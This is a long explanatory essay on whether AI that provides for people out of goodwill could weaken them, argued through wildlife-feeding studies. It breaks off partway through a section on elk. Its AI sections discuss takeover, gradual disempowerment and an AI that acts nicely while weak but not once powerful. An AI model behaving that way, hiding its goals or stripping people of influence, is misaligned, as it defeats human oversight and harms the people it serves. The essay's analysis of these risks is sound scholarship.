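# Benevolent provisioning: how being cared for by AI could weaken people, and what would prevent it

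## What benevolent provisioning is, and the argument that it could harm people

Benevolent provisioning means supplying others, out of care for them, with food or other necessities they would otherwise have to get themselves. The term provisioning comes from ecology, where it means people feeding wild animals. People who do this out of kindness have sometimes left the animals sicker, or worse off when the food stopped. AI may come to produce much of what people now work for, and a kind AI, or a kind owner of one, might give it to them. The worry is that this could weaken people in a comparable way while keeping them comfortable.

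Ecologists use "provisioning" for both deliberate and accidental feeding. Becker, Streicker and Altizer (2015), in *Linking anthropogenic resources to wildlife–pathogen dynamics*, count bird feeders, feeding stations and wildlife tourism as intentional provisioning, and farms, household waste and landfills as accidental provisioning. Either way, food becomes plentiful and predictable, and the animals may become more numerous, more crowded and better fed. *In Situ Provisioning Wildlife with Food, Water, or Shelter after Bushfires* also applies the word to water and shelter. According to *Individual variation and seasonality drive bird feeder use during winter*, more than 53 million people in the United States feed wildlife around their homes. Of these people, 95% feed birds, and they spend about $5 billion a year on seed and equipment.

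Only some of this feeding is benevolent. Landfills feed animals by accident, and tour operators bait stingrays to attract customers. Dubois and Fraser (2013), in *A Framework to Evaluate Wildlife Feeding*, sort intentional feeding into research, wildlife management, tourism, and "opportunistic" feeding in gardens and at roadsides. People feed animals because they enjoy contact with nature, want to feel useful, or want to make up for habitat that humans have destroyed. The closest model for a benevolent AI is someone who feeds garden birds because they believe the birds need help. Such an AI, or the people who control it, would supply income, food, housing, medical care or finished work for the recipients' own sake, with no wish to weaken or exploit them.

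That definition leaves out much of what people fear from AI. In a hostile takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes, whereas people might welcome every step of benevolent provisioning. A provider neglects people when it could help them but lets them go without. Exploitation requires the provider to take something from those it supplies, and it can do so even while feeding them well, as farmers do with sheep they shear and eat. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) places human relations with animals on a spectrum from care to exploitation, with pets and livestock far apart. Forcible paternalism overrides people's choices for their own good, while a benevolent provider, as defined here, leaves them free to refuse.

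The boundary with paternalism is the least firm of these. Someone who may refuse what the AI provides, but has no other supplier left, has no real choice. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) also cites the writer Brian Christian's point that caregivers often act against a person's immediate preferences to promote their overall flourishing. Rousse contrasts this kind of caring with catering, which gives people whatever they want, and holds that current AI systems overwhelmingly cater. A provider could cater with complete goodwill, and the argument is about that case.

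### Who does the providing

Three arrangements go under the same description, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

An AI might provide in its own right, holding resources and deciding what to give. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this case by writing the AI's payoff as

u_A = (1 − α)G + α·u_H

where G is what the AI achieves toward its own goal, u_H is how well humans do, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of the AI's care. At α = 0 the AI gives people resources only to pay for what they supply, such as labour. If both sides would still come out ahead at α = 0, Mohseni speaks of "exchange mutualism"; if the benefit to both requires a positive α, of "care mutualism". Benevolent provisioning by an AI belongs with care mutualism. The formula makes no claim about feelings. "Care" here describes what the AI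 reliably does, which is all the argument needs.

If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the provider is whoever controls it, as Mohseni notes. A government might tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income, or a company might give its products away. The goodwill then belongs to officials or owners, and it can end when they are replaced. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares such states to those that live on oil revenue. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries are the closer parallel because they provide for their citizens but allow them little political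 say.

The most familiar arrangement is a personal assistant that does one person's tasks. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an assistant that might first handle a person's schedule, then draft their emails, and eventually suggest their goals and manage the professional relationships needed to reach them. In its work on disempowerment patterns, the AI company Anthropic treats this reliance as a matter of degree, ranging from asking its model Claude "should I send this now?" to delegating every decision.

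An unhappy user can usually cancel an assistant or switch to another. That is a fair reply to worries about assistants, but not to worries about an AI that controls the food supply. Similarly, if chatbot users lose practice at writing, that does not mean their government can safely ignore them.

### What people might lose

Reliance means using a supply because it is there, whether or not one could manage without it. A driver who turns on satellite navigation for a route she knows well is relying on it. Dependence is stricter. A person is dependent on a supply if its withdrawal would leave them worse off than if it had never started. The driver is dependent if, ten years later, her phone dies and she cannot find her way across her own city, though she could have done so had she never used satellite navigation. This definition gives some odd-sounding results. Someone with type 1 diabetes relies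 on insulin completely but is not dependent on it in this sense, because without any insulin they would have died long before.

Other writers categorize these risks differently. The taxonomy in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) puts material dependence under overreliance and lists loss of human agency separately.

Agency is the ability to form one's own aims and act on them effectively. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, defines it similarly as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action. A clerk who decides to become a carpenter, trains, and finds work has exercised agency. She could lose it if her plans came from an assistant whose suggestions she never questioned, or if the plan was her own but nobody hired human carpenters any more.

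Resilience is the ability of a person or society to keep going and recover when a supply fails. A household with a wood stove and a full larder can get through a week without electricity. The stove and larder are its fallback capacity, which is what it can still use when the main provider fails.

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something by refusing, as when a nurse gets a raise because the ward could not easily replace her. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would have if the talks failed, and Mohseni's model shows why that may be poor protection. If b is how well off people were before AI, and δ is the fraction they would lose if bargaining failed, then failure leaves them with (1 − δ)b. Whenever δ is above zero, people can peacefully and sensibly accept a deal that leaves them worse off than before AI existed. This looks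 much like the effect of dependence, though the loss in Mohseni's model comes from conflict, or from competition for land, energy and materials, rather than from forgotten skills.

### The argument in five premises

1. Kindly feeding wild animals sometimes leaves them less able to cope, or more diseased.
2. The cause lies in the feeding relation, not in ill will.
3. Provisioning by AI would share the relevant features of that relation.
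4. People would then lose agency, resilience or bargaining power.
5. Those losses matter even if comfort stays high.

If all five premises hold, a provider with only good intentions could still seriously harm people. The premises draw on wildlife ecology, bargaining theory, political philosophy and research on automation, and no single work appears to state all of them.

The word "sometimes" in the first premise is right, because the animal cases show that kind feeding can do harm, not that it normally does. Across 132 pairings of host and pathogen, Becker and colleagues found that infection was higher with feeding in 24%, lower in 11%, and unrelated to feeding in the rest. *Assessing the Effects of Tourist Provisioning*, which concerns wild macaques in Morocco, assumes that health rises and then falls as total food increases, so that feeding helps hungry animals and may harm those that already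 have enough.

The evidence for the second premise is better. Dubois and Fraser report that one persistent bear feeder in British Columbia spoke of feeling protective towards "his" bears. In Christina Lake, a small town in the same province, officials killed 24 black bears in the summer of 2011 after a decade of illegal feeding at a private home. The neighbours had known about the feeding for years and had not thought of it as serious harm. Provisioning can also change animals' behaviour when nobody intends to feed them. Becker and colleagues note that some Spanish white storks have stopped migrating to Africa and now spend the winter on landfills. The second premise supports the conclusion that goodwill is not enough, but the provider's conduct still matters. Dubois and Fraser judge feeding for research and for wildlife management generally acceptable, and one of their tests is whether anyone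 can monitor the feeding and step in.

The argument depends most on the step from animals to people, which is also its least supported step. The features that seem to matter are a steady supply from a source the recipients do not control, the loss of other ways to get the same thing, and the possibility that the supply will stop. AI provisioning could have all of these. But unlike bears, people can foresee a shortage, store food, write down how things work and vote. Rejecting the comparison would not be enough to refute the argument, though, because direct evidence about people could still support the fourth premise.

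That evidence would have to cover two quite different mechanisms, one of which is disuse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "enfeeblement" when people gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilization and become, in a phrase Rousse quotes, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a danger he warns about. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be in people's capacity to care about anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which people who delegate their judgment lose the ability to tell when the AI's advice is inappropriate, and so delegate more.

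The other mechanism is displacement, and it accounts for most of the threat to bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought, and that this need ends once machines do the work. The comparison with fed animals doesn't help here, because a deer never had any leverage over the person feeding it. People whose work nobody needs would lose leverage even if they received nothing, so the gift doesn't cause the loss, but it does make it easier to bear and harder to see. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people keep considerable wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks, and the general prosperity may hide the change.

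This could matter even to people who are comfortable. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) finds that people who leave work voluntarily may fare much better than those who leave involuntarily, even when their material circumstances are the same, and that material dependence can itself erode agency. The finding concerns societies in which most working-age adults have jobs, and it may not hold in one where nobody does. Comfort also lasts only as long as the supply, and people with no leverage or fallback cannot keep the supply going. Some people would object even if the supply were certain to last. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, their partner and their vote, and argues that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely. This objection is about self-government, so showing that people are content would not answer it.

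### Prosperity without influence

The worst outcome the argument points to is permanent human disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists alongside human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilization. Humanity would lose meaningful influence over its long-term course, and every realistic way of regaining it, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". This could happen without a disaster if people and institutions handed over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until they had formal authority but no effective influence.

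Sienicki and Sienicki do not count dependence or temporary delegation as permanent disempowerment, so long as people can still change the AI's objectives, replace it or revise the rules. They distinguish two quantities. H, which runs from 0 to 1, describes how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q is the probability that people will avoid permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. A low H may be recoverable, and a low Q is a forecast, so neither shows that the loss has become permanent. The five premises lead only to a fall in H. An argument for permanent disempowerment must also explain why people could not later take their influence back, and facts about fed animals or lapsed skills do not explain that on their own.

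### The assumption that the AI cares

All this assumes that the provider wishes people well, which is a large assumption if the provider is an AI acting in its own right. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as Mohseni reports, thinks that AI will replace humans unless it feels towards them something like a mother's care for her child. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that racing to build superintelligent AI would end in human extinction, do not expect it to care. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that the horses that remained were useful or loved. They argue that humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, so survival would depend on its caring about them, and they think it unlikely to care even slightly.

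*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a current AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it may act nicely for many reasons that would not hold once it had far more power. Mohseni's model gives another reason to doubt that a little care would be enough. If an AI's goals are insatiable, the α needed to keep people as well off as they were before AI approaches 1 as the AI grows more capable.

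Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* grants that an AI that cared about humans and enjoyed having them around would not kill them. The argument about benevolent provisioning concerns what else could go wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the question never arises for an AI acting on its own account. It still arises for states, companies and personal assistants, because a government can distribute what much weaker systems produce, and a person can rely on an assistant that has no goals of its own.

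## Does feeding make wild animals unable to feed themselves?

The argument's first premise, that well-meant feeding sometimes leaves wild animals less able to cope, can mean several things. The mildest claim is that feeding changes where animals go and what they eat, which may do no harm. Biologists can establish such changes by tracking the animals or studying their diet. A stronger claim is that individual adults lose their skill at finding natural food because they stop practising. To show this, researchers have to stop the feeding and compare animals that used the food with animals that never had it, in the same weather and similar habitat.

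Young animals may also never learn to find wild food, for example if their mother takes them to a rubbish dump every summer instead of to where berries grow. If so, animals that grew up before the feeding began should manage when it ends, but those raised on it should not. Feeding over several generations could also change what animals inherit, because individuals that would have starved survive and breed. Separating the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing requires raising descendants of fed and unfed populations under the same conditions.

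A crowd of birds at a feeder shows only that the birds have changed their habits, though people often think it means they have forgotten how to forage.

### Chickadees with and without feeders

The clearest test of lost skill comes from the black-capped chickadee, a small songbird that stays in the northern United States all winter. A chickadee can lose up to a tenth of its weight overnight, so one that became even slightly worse at foraging might well die.

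Brittingham and Temple (1988), in *Impacts of supplemental feeding on survival rates of black-capped chickadees*, found that 69% of chickadees with access to extra food survived the winter, compared with 37% of those without it. Monthly survival rates were 95% and 87%. Most of the difference occurred in months with more than five days below −18°C, when birds without a feeder probably could not gather enough energy from scattered natural food.

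In *Does Winter Bird Feeding Promote Dependency?* (1992), the same two ecologists, Brittingham and Temple, looked at what happens once the food is gone. They compared an area of Wisconsin woodland that had had a feeder every winter for 25 years with one that had never had a feeder. In the winter of 1984–85, neither site had a feeder within two kilometres, which is farther than most chickadees travel in winter. The researchers followed 49 marked chickadees that had regularly used the old feeder and 35 at the other site. Average monthly survival was 84% for the former feeder users and 85% for the others.

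These results show why reliance and dependence need separate words. Of 100 chickadees with a feeder, about 69 live to spring, compared with 37 without one, so about 32 rely on the seed to survive. If the birds were dependent, losing the feeder would leave them worse off than if they had never had one, but they survived at the same rate as birds that had never seen a feeder. Someone who watched only the site with the feeder would see monthly survival drop from about 95% to 84% when the seed stopped, and would probably conclude that feeding had made the birds helpless. (The two figures come from different winters, so the drop is only illustrative.)

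Brittingham and Temple gave the plausible explanation that their chickadees had never stopped finding food elsewhere. Even with sunflower seed always available, the birds had taken only about 21% of their daily energy from the feeder. Chickadees seem to keep track of several patches of food at once and to go on sampling other places however rich any one patch is, which makes sense because ice may cover their best patch overnight.

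The experiment was small, though. Each average is based on five monthly estimates that varied by 12 or 13 percentage points, so the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. Feeding had raised monthly survival by eight points in the earlier study, and this experiment could easily have missed a loss of the same size. Ten of the 35 never-fed birds were also in their first winter, while all the former feeder users were older. If young birds are more likely to die, this age difference would have made the former feeder users look better by comparison.

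Brittingham and Temple were testing for lost skill, so they did not study what happens when a feeder empties unexpectedly in midwinter. They suspected this does less harm than people think. They also warned against applying their result to towns, where natural food may be scarcer, or to migrants that do not know the area.

In an experiment published in 2021, researchers at Oregon State University tested whether chickadees use feeders more when times are hard. They clipped two or four flight feathers from each wing of some of 67 tagged birds, so that flying would take more energy. The clipped birds visited the feeders less than the unclipped birds at first, but just as often within about two weeks. They may have been avoiding predators while they got used to their damaged wings, or eating seeds they had hidden earlier. Since nobody took the feeders away, the experiment is evidence about reliance,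 not dependence, and it took place where winters are mild.

### The Yellowstone dumps

The grizzly bears of Yellowstone National Park seem to suggest the opposite. Bears began gathering to eat garbage behind the park's hotels in the 1880s. According to the National Park Service's *History of Bear Management*, a "Lunch Counter - For Bears Only" operated near the Old Faithful geyser from 1921 until the mid-1930s, and hundreds of people went to the dumps each night to watch. The case can show what a food supply does to bears, though the feeding was waste disposal and entertainment more than kindness.

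In 1963 an official advisory board recommended that national parks recreate natural ecosystems. Jack Anderson, who became Yellowstone's superintendent in 1967, and his lead biologist, Glen Cole, decided to close the dumps. John and Frank Craighead, who had studied the park's grizzlies since 1959, thought this could threaten the bears' survival there unless the park took precautions. They suspected that development in and around the park had reduced natural food below what the bears needed. Park officials replied that bears had lived in the area for millennia and could continue to do so.

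According to the National Park Service's *Preserving Nature in the National Parks*, the dispute narrowed to whether to close the dumps suddenly or gradually. The Craigheads wanted to close them gradually and monitor the bears, to give them time to adjust. Anderson tried a gradual closure first, then decided that a quick one would be safer for both people and bears. Safety was a pressing concern because grizzlies had killed two women in Glacier National Park on a single night in August 1967. According to USGS, the federal government's earth-science agency, the park's staff also wanted to act quickly to stop bears from passing their reliance on human food to another generation.

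The park closed its Rabbit Creek dump in 1970 and its last large one, Trout Creek, in 1971. The Forest Service closed the dump at West Yellowstone, just outside the boundary, that same year. In *Progress in Restoring a Natural Grizzly Bear Population in Yellowstone National Park*, Cole estimated that up to 100 different grizzlies had used Trout Creek and up to 40 each of the others.

Many bears then died. USGS counts at least 229 grizzly deaths in the region between 1967 and 1972. Craighead, Varney and Craighead (1974), in *A Population Analysis of the Yellowstone Grizzly Bears*, have a slightly lower total, 215, but they break it down by year:

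| Year | Recorded grizzly deaths |
|---|---|
| 1959–66, yearly average | 16 |
| 1967 | 43 |
| 1968 | 21 |
| 1969 | 23 |
| 1970 | 53 |
| 1971 | 48 |
| 1972 | 27 |

The closures can't be blamed for all of these deaths. At the earlier rate, about 95 bears would have died in those six years anyway, which leaves an excess of about 120. The 43 deaths in 1967 are also hard to attribute to the closures, because the largest dump was still open. But the two worst years were those in which the last large dumps closed, and the population was small. Craighead and colleagues estimated that the region had 218 grizzlies in 1970, so the deaths recorded that year amounted to almost one bear in four. By their best estimate, the population fell from 245 in 1967 to 136 in 1974.

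Cole was more hopeful. He thought there had been 250 to 300 bears in 1970 and expected the population to recover by 1972 or 1973, but it did not. The government listed grizzlies in the lower 48 states as threatened in 1975, partly because of the deaths at Yellowstone. *Population dynamics of Yellowstone grizzly bears* (1985), a computer-aided review of the evidence, suggested that the population had still not recovered and might decline further.

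The bears later recovered without being fed again. Federal agencies ordered people to store food out of bears' reach and reduced sheep grazing in bear country, and the park stopped culling elk and bison, which bears eat. Van Manen, Costello and colleagues associate the protective measures with higher survival, steady population growth and a return to lost range in *Forty Years of Grizzly Bear Recovery in the Greater Yellowstone Ecosystem*. The latest estimate is 1,055 grizzlies, according to Montana Free Press' *Are Greater Yellowstone grizzly bears great enough?* (2026). They are still listed as threatened. The government tried to delist them in 2007 and 2017 but lost in court both times, and it has until December 18, 2026 to publish a new decision.

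There are now about four times as many grizzlies as the Craigheads estimated at the height of the dump era, although the figures are not strictly comparable because counting methods have changed since the 1960s and the bears now occupy more land. The dumps may have affected individual bears, but they did not leave the population permanently unable to live on natural food.

### What killed the bears

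People killed most of the bears whose deaths are on record. *Preserving Nature in the National Parks* reports about 88 killings in or near the park in the first two years after closure, mainly to protect humans. Cole lists the causes of death for 1971, and starvation is not among them. Inside the park, staff killed four grizzlies intentionally and two by accident, and a car killed another. Around West Yellowstone twelve died: officials killed five, poachers shot three, hunters legally killed three, and one did not recover from the drugs used to capture it.

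The bears had gone looking for human food elsewhere. *Status of the Yellowstone Grizzly Bear Population* (John Craighead, 1998) reports that they immediately moved into campgrounds and other developed areas, where staff captured and killed many of them. *Bear Management in Yellowstone National Park, 1960-93* (Gunther, 1994) reports that the park moved an average of 38 grizzlies a year to remote areas during the first three years of its new programme, and removed another 12 a year from the population. Most of the early conflicts involved bears that had learned to seek out human food aggressively.

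Park policy also accounts for some of the deaths. In the 1960s rangers repeatedly trapped and relocated grizzlies that frequented campgrounds, and many came back. From 1970 rangers tried harder to remove such bears promptly, and killed some that returned. Under the old rules, a hungry bear that came back might have lived longer.

Death records are biased toward human killings, however, because people tend to know about the bears they kill, while a bear that starves in a remote valley may never be found. The Craigheads calculated that even before the closures, recorded deaths were only slightly more than half of the total. Radio collars reduce the problem. *Rates and causes of grizzly bear mortality* (McLellan et al., 1999) covers 388 collared grizzlies in 13 areas of the Rocky and Columbia mountains between 1975 and 1997. Of the 99 that died or probably died, people had killed 77–85%. Since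 people are the usual cause of death for grizzlies in such places, a long list of human killings at Yellowstone is not enough to show that the closures led to deaths through conflict with people. The sharp rise in those killings and the bears' movement into campgrounds are better evidence.

People still kill many grizzlies. *Record Yellowstone grizzly deaths don't spell trouble for the population, biologist says* (Merzbach, 2026) reports more than 80 deaths in the region this year, mostly because of humans, in a population that researchers consider stable. Those deaths amount to about 8% of the current population estimate, a far smaller share than in 1970.

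Hunger and conflict are also hard to separate, because a bear that is short of food will look for it near people. Mattson, Blanchard and Knight (1992), in *Yellowstone grizzly bear mortality, human habituation, and whitebark pine seed crops*, compared years when the whitebark pine, a high-altitude tree, produced many seeds with years when it produced few. In the poor years, managers trapped bears 6.2 times as often, and adult females died at 2.3 times the rate. More bears were feeding close to roads and buildings in those years because the seed crop had failed, not because the bears had lost any skill.

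There is some evidence that the bears that survived the closures ate less well. Blanchard's *Size and growth patterns of the Yellowstone grizzly bear* (1987) found that they were smaller and lighter than bears had been in 1959–70. The Craigheads found that the average litter shrank from about 2.2 cubs in 1959–69 to 1.9 in 1970–73. They blamed the abrupt closures, and suggested that the bears had to learn to use natural foods they had not eaten before. But a bear that loses a rich source of food will be thinner even if it forages well. Climate could also explain the smaller litters, since *Climate and reproduction of grizzly bears in Yellowstone National Park* (1978) found that litter size varied with it.

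The bears still foraged while the dumps were open. The Craigheads tracked them miles from the dumps in spring and autumn. John Craighead reports that after the dumps closed, the surviving bears spread out over 15 years and made fuller use of natural foods, but he found no evidence that they discovered anything as nourishing as the dumps.

So a bear could depend on people for food without having forgotten how to forage. Mattson and colleagues found that people killed bears accustomed to humans and their food 3.1 times as often as other bears. A grizzly that learned to look for food among people, and died in a campground because of it, was worse off than if the dump had never existed, even though it could probably still dig for roots.

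### Would a gradual closure have been better?

Nobody knows whether a gradual closure would have saved more bears, because there was only one population and one closure, with no other case to compare. The Craigheads predicted that grizzlies would range more widely and have more conflict with people, and the National Park Service acknowledges that this happened in the first years. But a slow closure might have caused much of the same conflict, and would have given more cubs time to learn the way to the dumps. The park also blocked the research that would have helped most. When the Craigheads asked to keep tracking the bears, Anderson refused and ordered rangers to remove the researchers' coloured tags from any bear they caught, saying that the tags spoiled the scenery.

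The park's case looks stronger over a longer period. From 1960 to 1969 it left the dumps open but removed troublesome bears, 332 black bears and 39 grizzlies. Injuries to people from both species hardly fell, from an average of 48 a year to 45. After the park cut off the food, injuries dropped to 10 a year within three years, and to about one a year after 1983. The park also had to remove far fewer bears. Meagher and Phillips (1983), in *Restoration of Natural Populations of Grizzly and Black Bears in Yellowstone*, report that by the summer of 1979 the bears that knew the park's old sources of human food appeared to be gone.

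Some bears had adapted, and relocation became more successful. By Cole's figures, a third of the relocations in 1968 and 1969 kept a bear out of developed areas, compared with about 80% in 1971. He attributed part of the improvement to the removal of bears that had already learned to return. The closure harmed the bears that people had taught to eat garbage, and the bears that benefited most were born later.

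### Whether the young learn, and what they inherit

The park's worry about the next generation was reasonable, but the Yellowstone records do not show how cubs raised at the dumps fared compared with older bears. Animals raised in captivity provide better evidence about upbringing. Jule, Leaver and Lea (2008), in *The effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores*, reviewed 45 releases of carnivores into the wild. About a third of the captive-born animals survived, compared with about half of those caught in the wild and moved. Captive-born animals were especially prone to starvation, disease and failure to avoid predators and competitors. As at Yellowstone, humans directly caused more than half of all the deaths. This is good evidence that animals can fail to learn what they need, but captivity deprives them of much more than practice at finding food, including experience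 of avoiding roads and rival packs.

Feeding can also harm the young without affecting their ability to forage. At Monkey Mia in Western Australia, tourists hand fish to a few wild dolphins under supervision. *Long-term impacts of fish provisioning on the behavior and survival of wild bottlenose dolphins* (Foroughirad and Mann, 2013) examines the effects over nearly three decades. In the early years, the calves of fed mothers died unusually often. In the mid-1990s, managers set stricter limits on how much fish the dolphins received and when, and calf survival improved. The most likely cause of the early deaths is that mothers gave their calves less care while waiting in the shallows for fish. Feeding continued under the new limits, so the improvement shows that how people feed animals can matter as much as whether they do.

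The best evidence for inherited change comes from steelhead, a trout that migrates to the sea. *Genetic Effects of Captive Breeding Cause a Rapid, Cumulative Fitness Decline in the Wild* (Araki, Cooper and Blouin, 2007) used DNA to trace the family trees of steelhead returning to the Hood River in Oregon. It compared hatchery fish with two wild parents to hatchery fish with one wild parent and one hatchery-raised parent. The fish with a hatchery-raised parent left far fewer offspring in the river, and upbringing could not explain the difference because both groups had grown up in the same hatchery. Across their comparisons, the researchers estimated that each generation of captive rearing cut reproductive success in the wild by about 40%.

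This effect is large and fast, but a hatchery does much more than feed fish. Staff choose which fish breed, and nearly all the young survive the stage at which most wild ones die. Birds that use a garden feeder still face predators and weather, and still choose their own mates. It would be a mistake to expect an effect close to 40% in birds that get a fifth of their energy from sunflower seed.

Feeding caused a different problem for the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. Conservationists gave the few remaining females extra food to help them breed, but the well-fed mothers produced too many sons. *Sex allocation theory aids species conservation* (Robertson et al., 2006) describes how the team removed this bias by adjusting the feeding so that females were in good enough condition to breed but not so heavy that they favoured sons. The birds had not lost any skill, and the feeders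 could correct their mistake because they were weighing the mothers and checking the sex of the chicks.

### Which effects have good support

Good evidence shows that feeding changes wild animals' diet and movement. These changes are often harmless, but they become dangerous when they bring animals into conflict with people, as they did with the grizzlies, or crowd them together, which can spread disease. There is no good evidence that feeding makes wild adults lose the ability to forage. The one direct test found no sign of it, but the test was imprecise and the birds had kept finding most of their own food, so it doesn't show what would happen to an animal that got nearly all its food from people for years.

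There is good evidence that animals raised in captivity can fail to learn skills they need, and good evidence of inherited decline in hatchery fish, whose breeding people control as well as their food. Both effects are possible but largely untested in free-living animals that visit a feeder or a dump. The premise that feeding sometimes leaves animals less able to cope therefore still holds, mostly because fed animals may go to the wrong places when the food stops, and much less because they have forgotten how to feed themselves.

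## How feeding sites concentrate disease

Even an animal that forages well may catch a disease at a feeder. The Yellowstone bears got into trouble when their food stopped, but disease can spread while the food is still arriving, among animals that look well fed. Disease is therefore a separate reason to think that well-meant feeding sometimes does harm.

### What feeding does to an infection

Crowding is the most obvious mechanism. Animals that would have searched separately for scattered food gather in one place, where they touch each other and foul the ground they eat from. Wild raccoons given concentrated food had more contact with one another, and more of them carried internal parasites, according to Becker and colleagues. Larger numbers do not always increase exposure to disease, though. Vampire bats in bigger colonies, for example, are no more likely to have been exposed to the rabies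 virus.

Reliable food also gives animals less reason to migrate. Migration keeps infection down in a herd because the animals leave contaminated ground for part of the year and some of the sick ones die on the way. A herd that stays beside its food supply loses both protections.

The food itself can improve or harm animals' health. Kit foxes living in Californian suburbs, where food and water are plentiful, were in better condition than foxes in a nearby reserve and seemed to have stronger immune defences. But in the Bahamas, rock iguanas fed cereal and grapes by tourists carried more hookworm. Food meant to help imperial eagles breed contained drugs that weakened their immune systems, and the eagles picked up several infections.

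Even good food can help disease spread, because a well-fed animal may survive an infection that would have killed a hungry one and go on infecting others. Feeding can also raise the birth rate, which adds young animals that have no immunity. But it may keep parasites out of the diet. Gulls that eat city waste eat fewer snails and crustaceans, which carry parasitic worms, and so have fewer worms.

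### How the effects add up

Epidemiologists combine these effects in R0, the average number of new infections that one case causes when every other animal is susceptible. The disease can spread if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Becker and colleagues work with a model that sorts animals into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and they let feeding alter the rates at which animals pass between these groups. In simplified form:

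dS/dt = B − αδSI − μS

dI/dt = αδSI − (μ + ν + γ)I

dR/dt = γI − μR

B is the number of births, α is how often animals meet, δ is the chance that a meeting with an infected animal passes on the disease, μ is the ordinary death rate, ν is the extra death rate among the sick, and γ is the rate of recovery. All of these except γ depend on ρ, the level of feeding, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (intensive).

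At the start of an outbreak almost all N animals are susceptible, so one infected animal causes αδN new infections per week. It stays infectious for 1/(μ + ν + γ) weeks on average, until it dies or recovers. Multiplying the two gives

R0(ρ) = α(ρ)·δ(ρ)·N(ρ) / (μ(ρ) + ν(ρ) + γ)

Crowding raises α, and births raise N. Food lowers δ if it is good and raises it if it is poor. Better survival shrinks the denominator, which raises R0.

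The following numbers are invented. They describe a herd of 100 animals that people either leave alone, feed well at many scattered points, or feed equally well at a single trough.

| Invented example | No feeding | Scattered feeding | Single trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings per animal per week (αN) | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Chance that a meeting infects (δ) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| New infections per case per week | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
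| Weekly rate at which cases end (μ + ν + γ) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| R0 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 2.14 |

Scattered feeding stops the disease, and the single trough makes it much worse, even though the food and the animals' immunity are the same in both. Feeding also keeps sick animals alive longer, which gives them more time to infect others. If sick animals at the scattered points died as fast as unfed ones, R0 there would be 0.75 instead of 0.86.

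Whether moderate feeding is safe depends on the animal and the disease, so researchers have to measure it. In one set of simulations that Becker and colleagues describe, moderate feeding pushed R0 below 1 by strengthening immunity, and heavier feeding raised it again as crowding increased. A model of water fleas and a fungus that infects them gave the opposite result, with R0 highest at moderate levels of food.

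### What field studies have found

Becker and colleagues report mixed results for 132 pairings of host and pathogen from 23 field studies. Feeding had no clear relation to infection in 65% of the pairings, and the average effect across all of them was not significantly positive or negative.

Infection varied with the source of the food. It was higher where wildlife managers fed animals on purpose and where people fed them for recreation. Infection, especially with worms and protozoa, was lower in animals that ate urban waste. Deliberate feeding therefore did more to spread disease than accidental feeding, which is some support for the premise that ill will is not the cause. Good intentions are unlikely to be the cause either, since managers and tourists tend to put food in the same place repeatedly, while waste may replace prey that carries parasites.

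In studies that recorded behaviour, contact between animals mostly rose with feeding, and infection rose with it. Neither population size nor density predicted infection, which suggests that gathering at the food matters more than the number of animals. This part of the problem also has the clearest human parallel, since people who all use one AI system may share its failures. Infection was higher both in fed animals in better condition and in those in worse condition. Both results fit the model, because strong animals can carry an infection for longer and weak ones catch it more easily.

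These averages are rough. Many of the 132 pairings come from the same study, and a finding of "no relation" may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. The best statistical model, which used the type of pathogen and the source of food, explained about 18% of the variation.

A later synthesis by the same three researchers, *Using host species traits to understand the consequences of resource provisioning* (Becker, Streicker and Altizer, 2017), used more than twice as much evidence to find out which animals are most at risk. It analysed 342 pairings from 61 studies and 56 host species. The results were again mixed, but differences between species explained part of the variation. Feeding raised infection with bacteria, viruses, fungi and protozoa most in species that range widely and eat many kinds of food, plausibly because wide-ranging animals change their habits most when they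 settle beside a feeder. For worms, the type of feeding still mattered more than the kind of animal.

### The elk of Jackson Hole

People in northwestern Wyoming have fed elk in winter for more than a century. By the end of the nineteenth century, ranches and the growing town of Jackson had taken over much of the low ground where the elk wintered. Many elk died in several hard winters, and elk raided the hay that ranchers had stored for their cattle. Residents and officials decided to feed them, partly out of mercy and partly to protect the hay. The feeding began in the winter of 1910–11, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement National Elk Refuge Bison and Elk Management Plan* (2026). In 1912 Congress provided $45,000 to buy and maintain a winter reserve, now the National Elk Refuge.

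Refuge staff now give each elk about eight pounds of alfalfa pellets a day. Since 1995, they have fed an average of 7,050 elk per feeding season, usually for about two months. They have skipped feeding in only 11 years since 1912, most recently in the winter of 2026. The refuge's natural forage could support about 5,000 elk in an average year, so feeding sustains more elk there than the land could alone.

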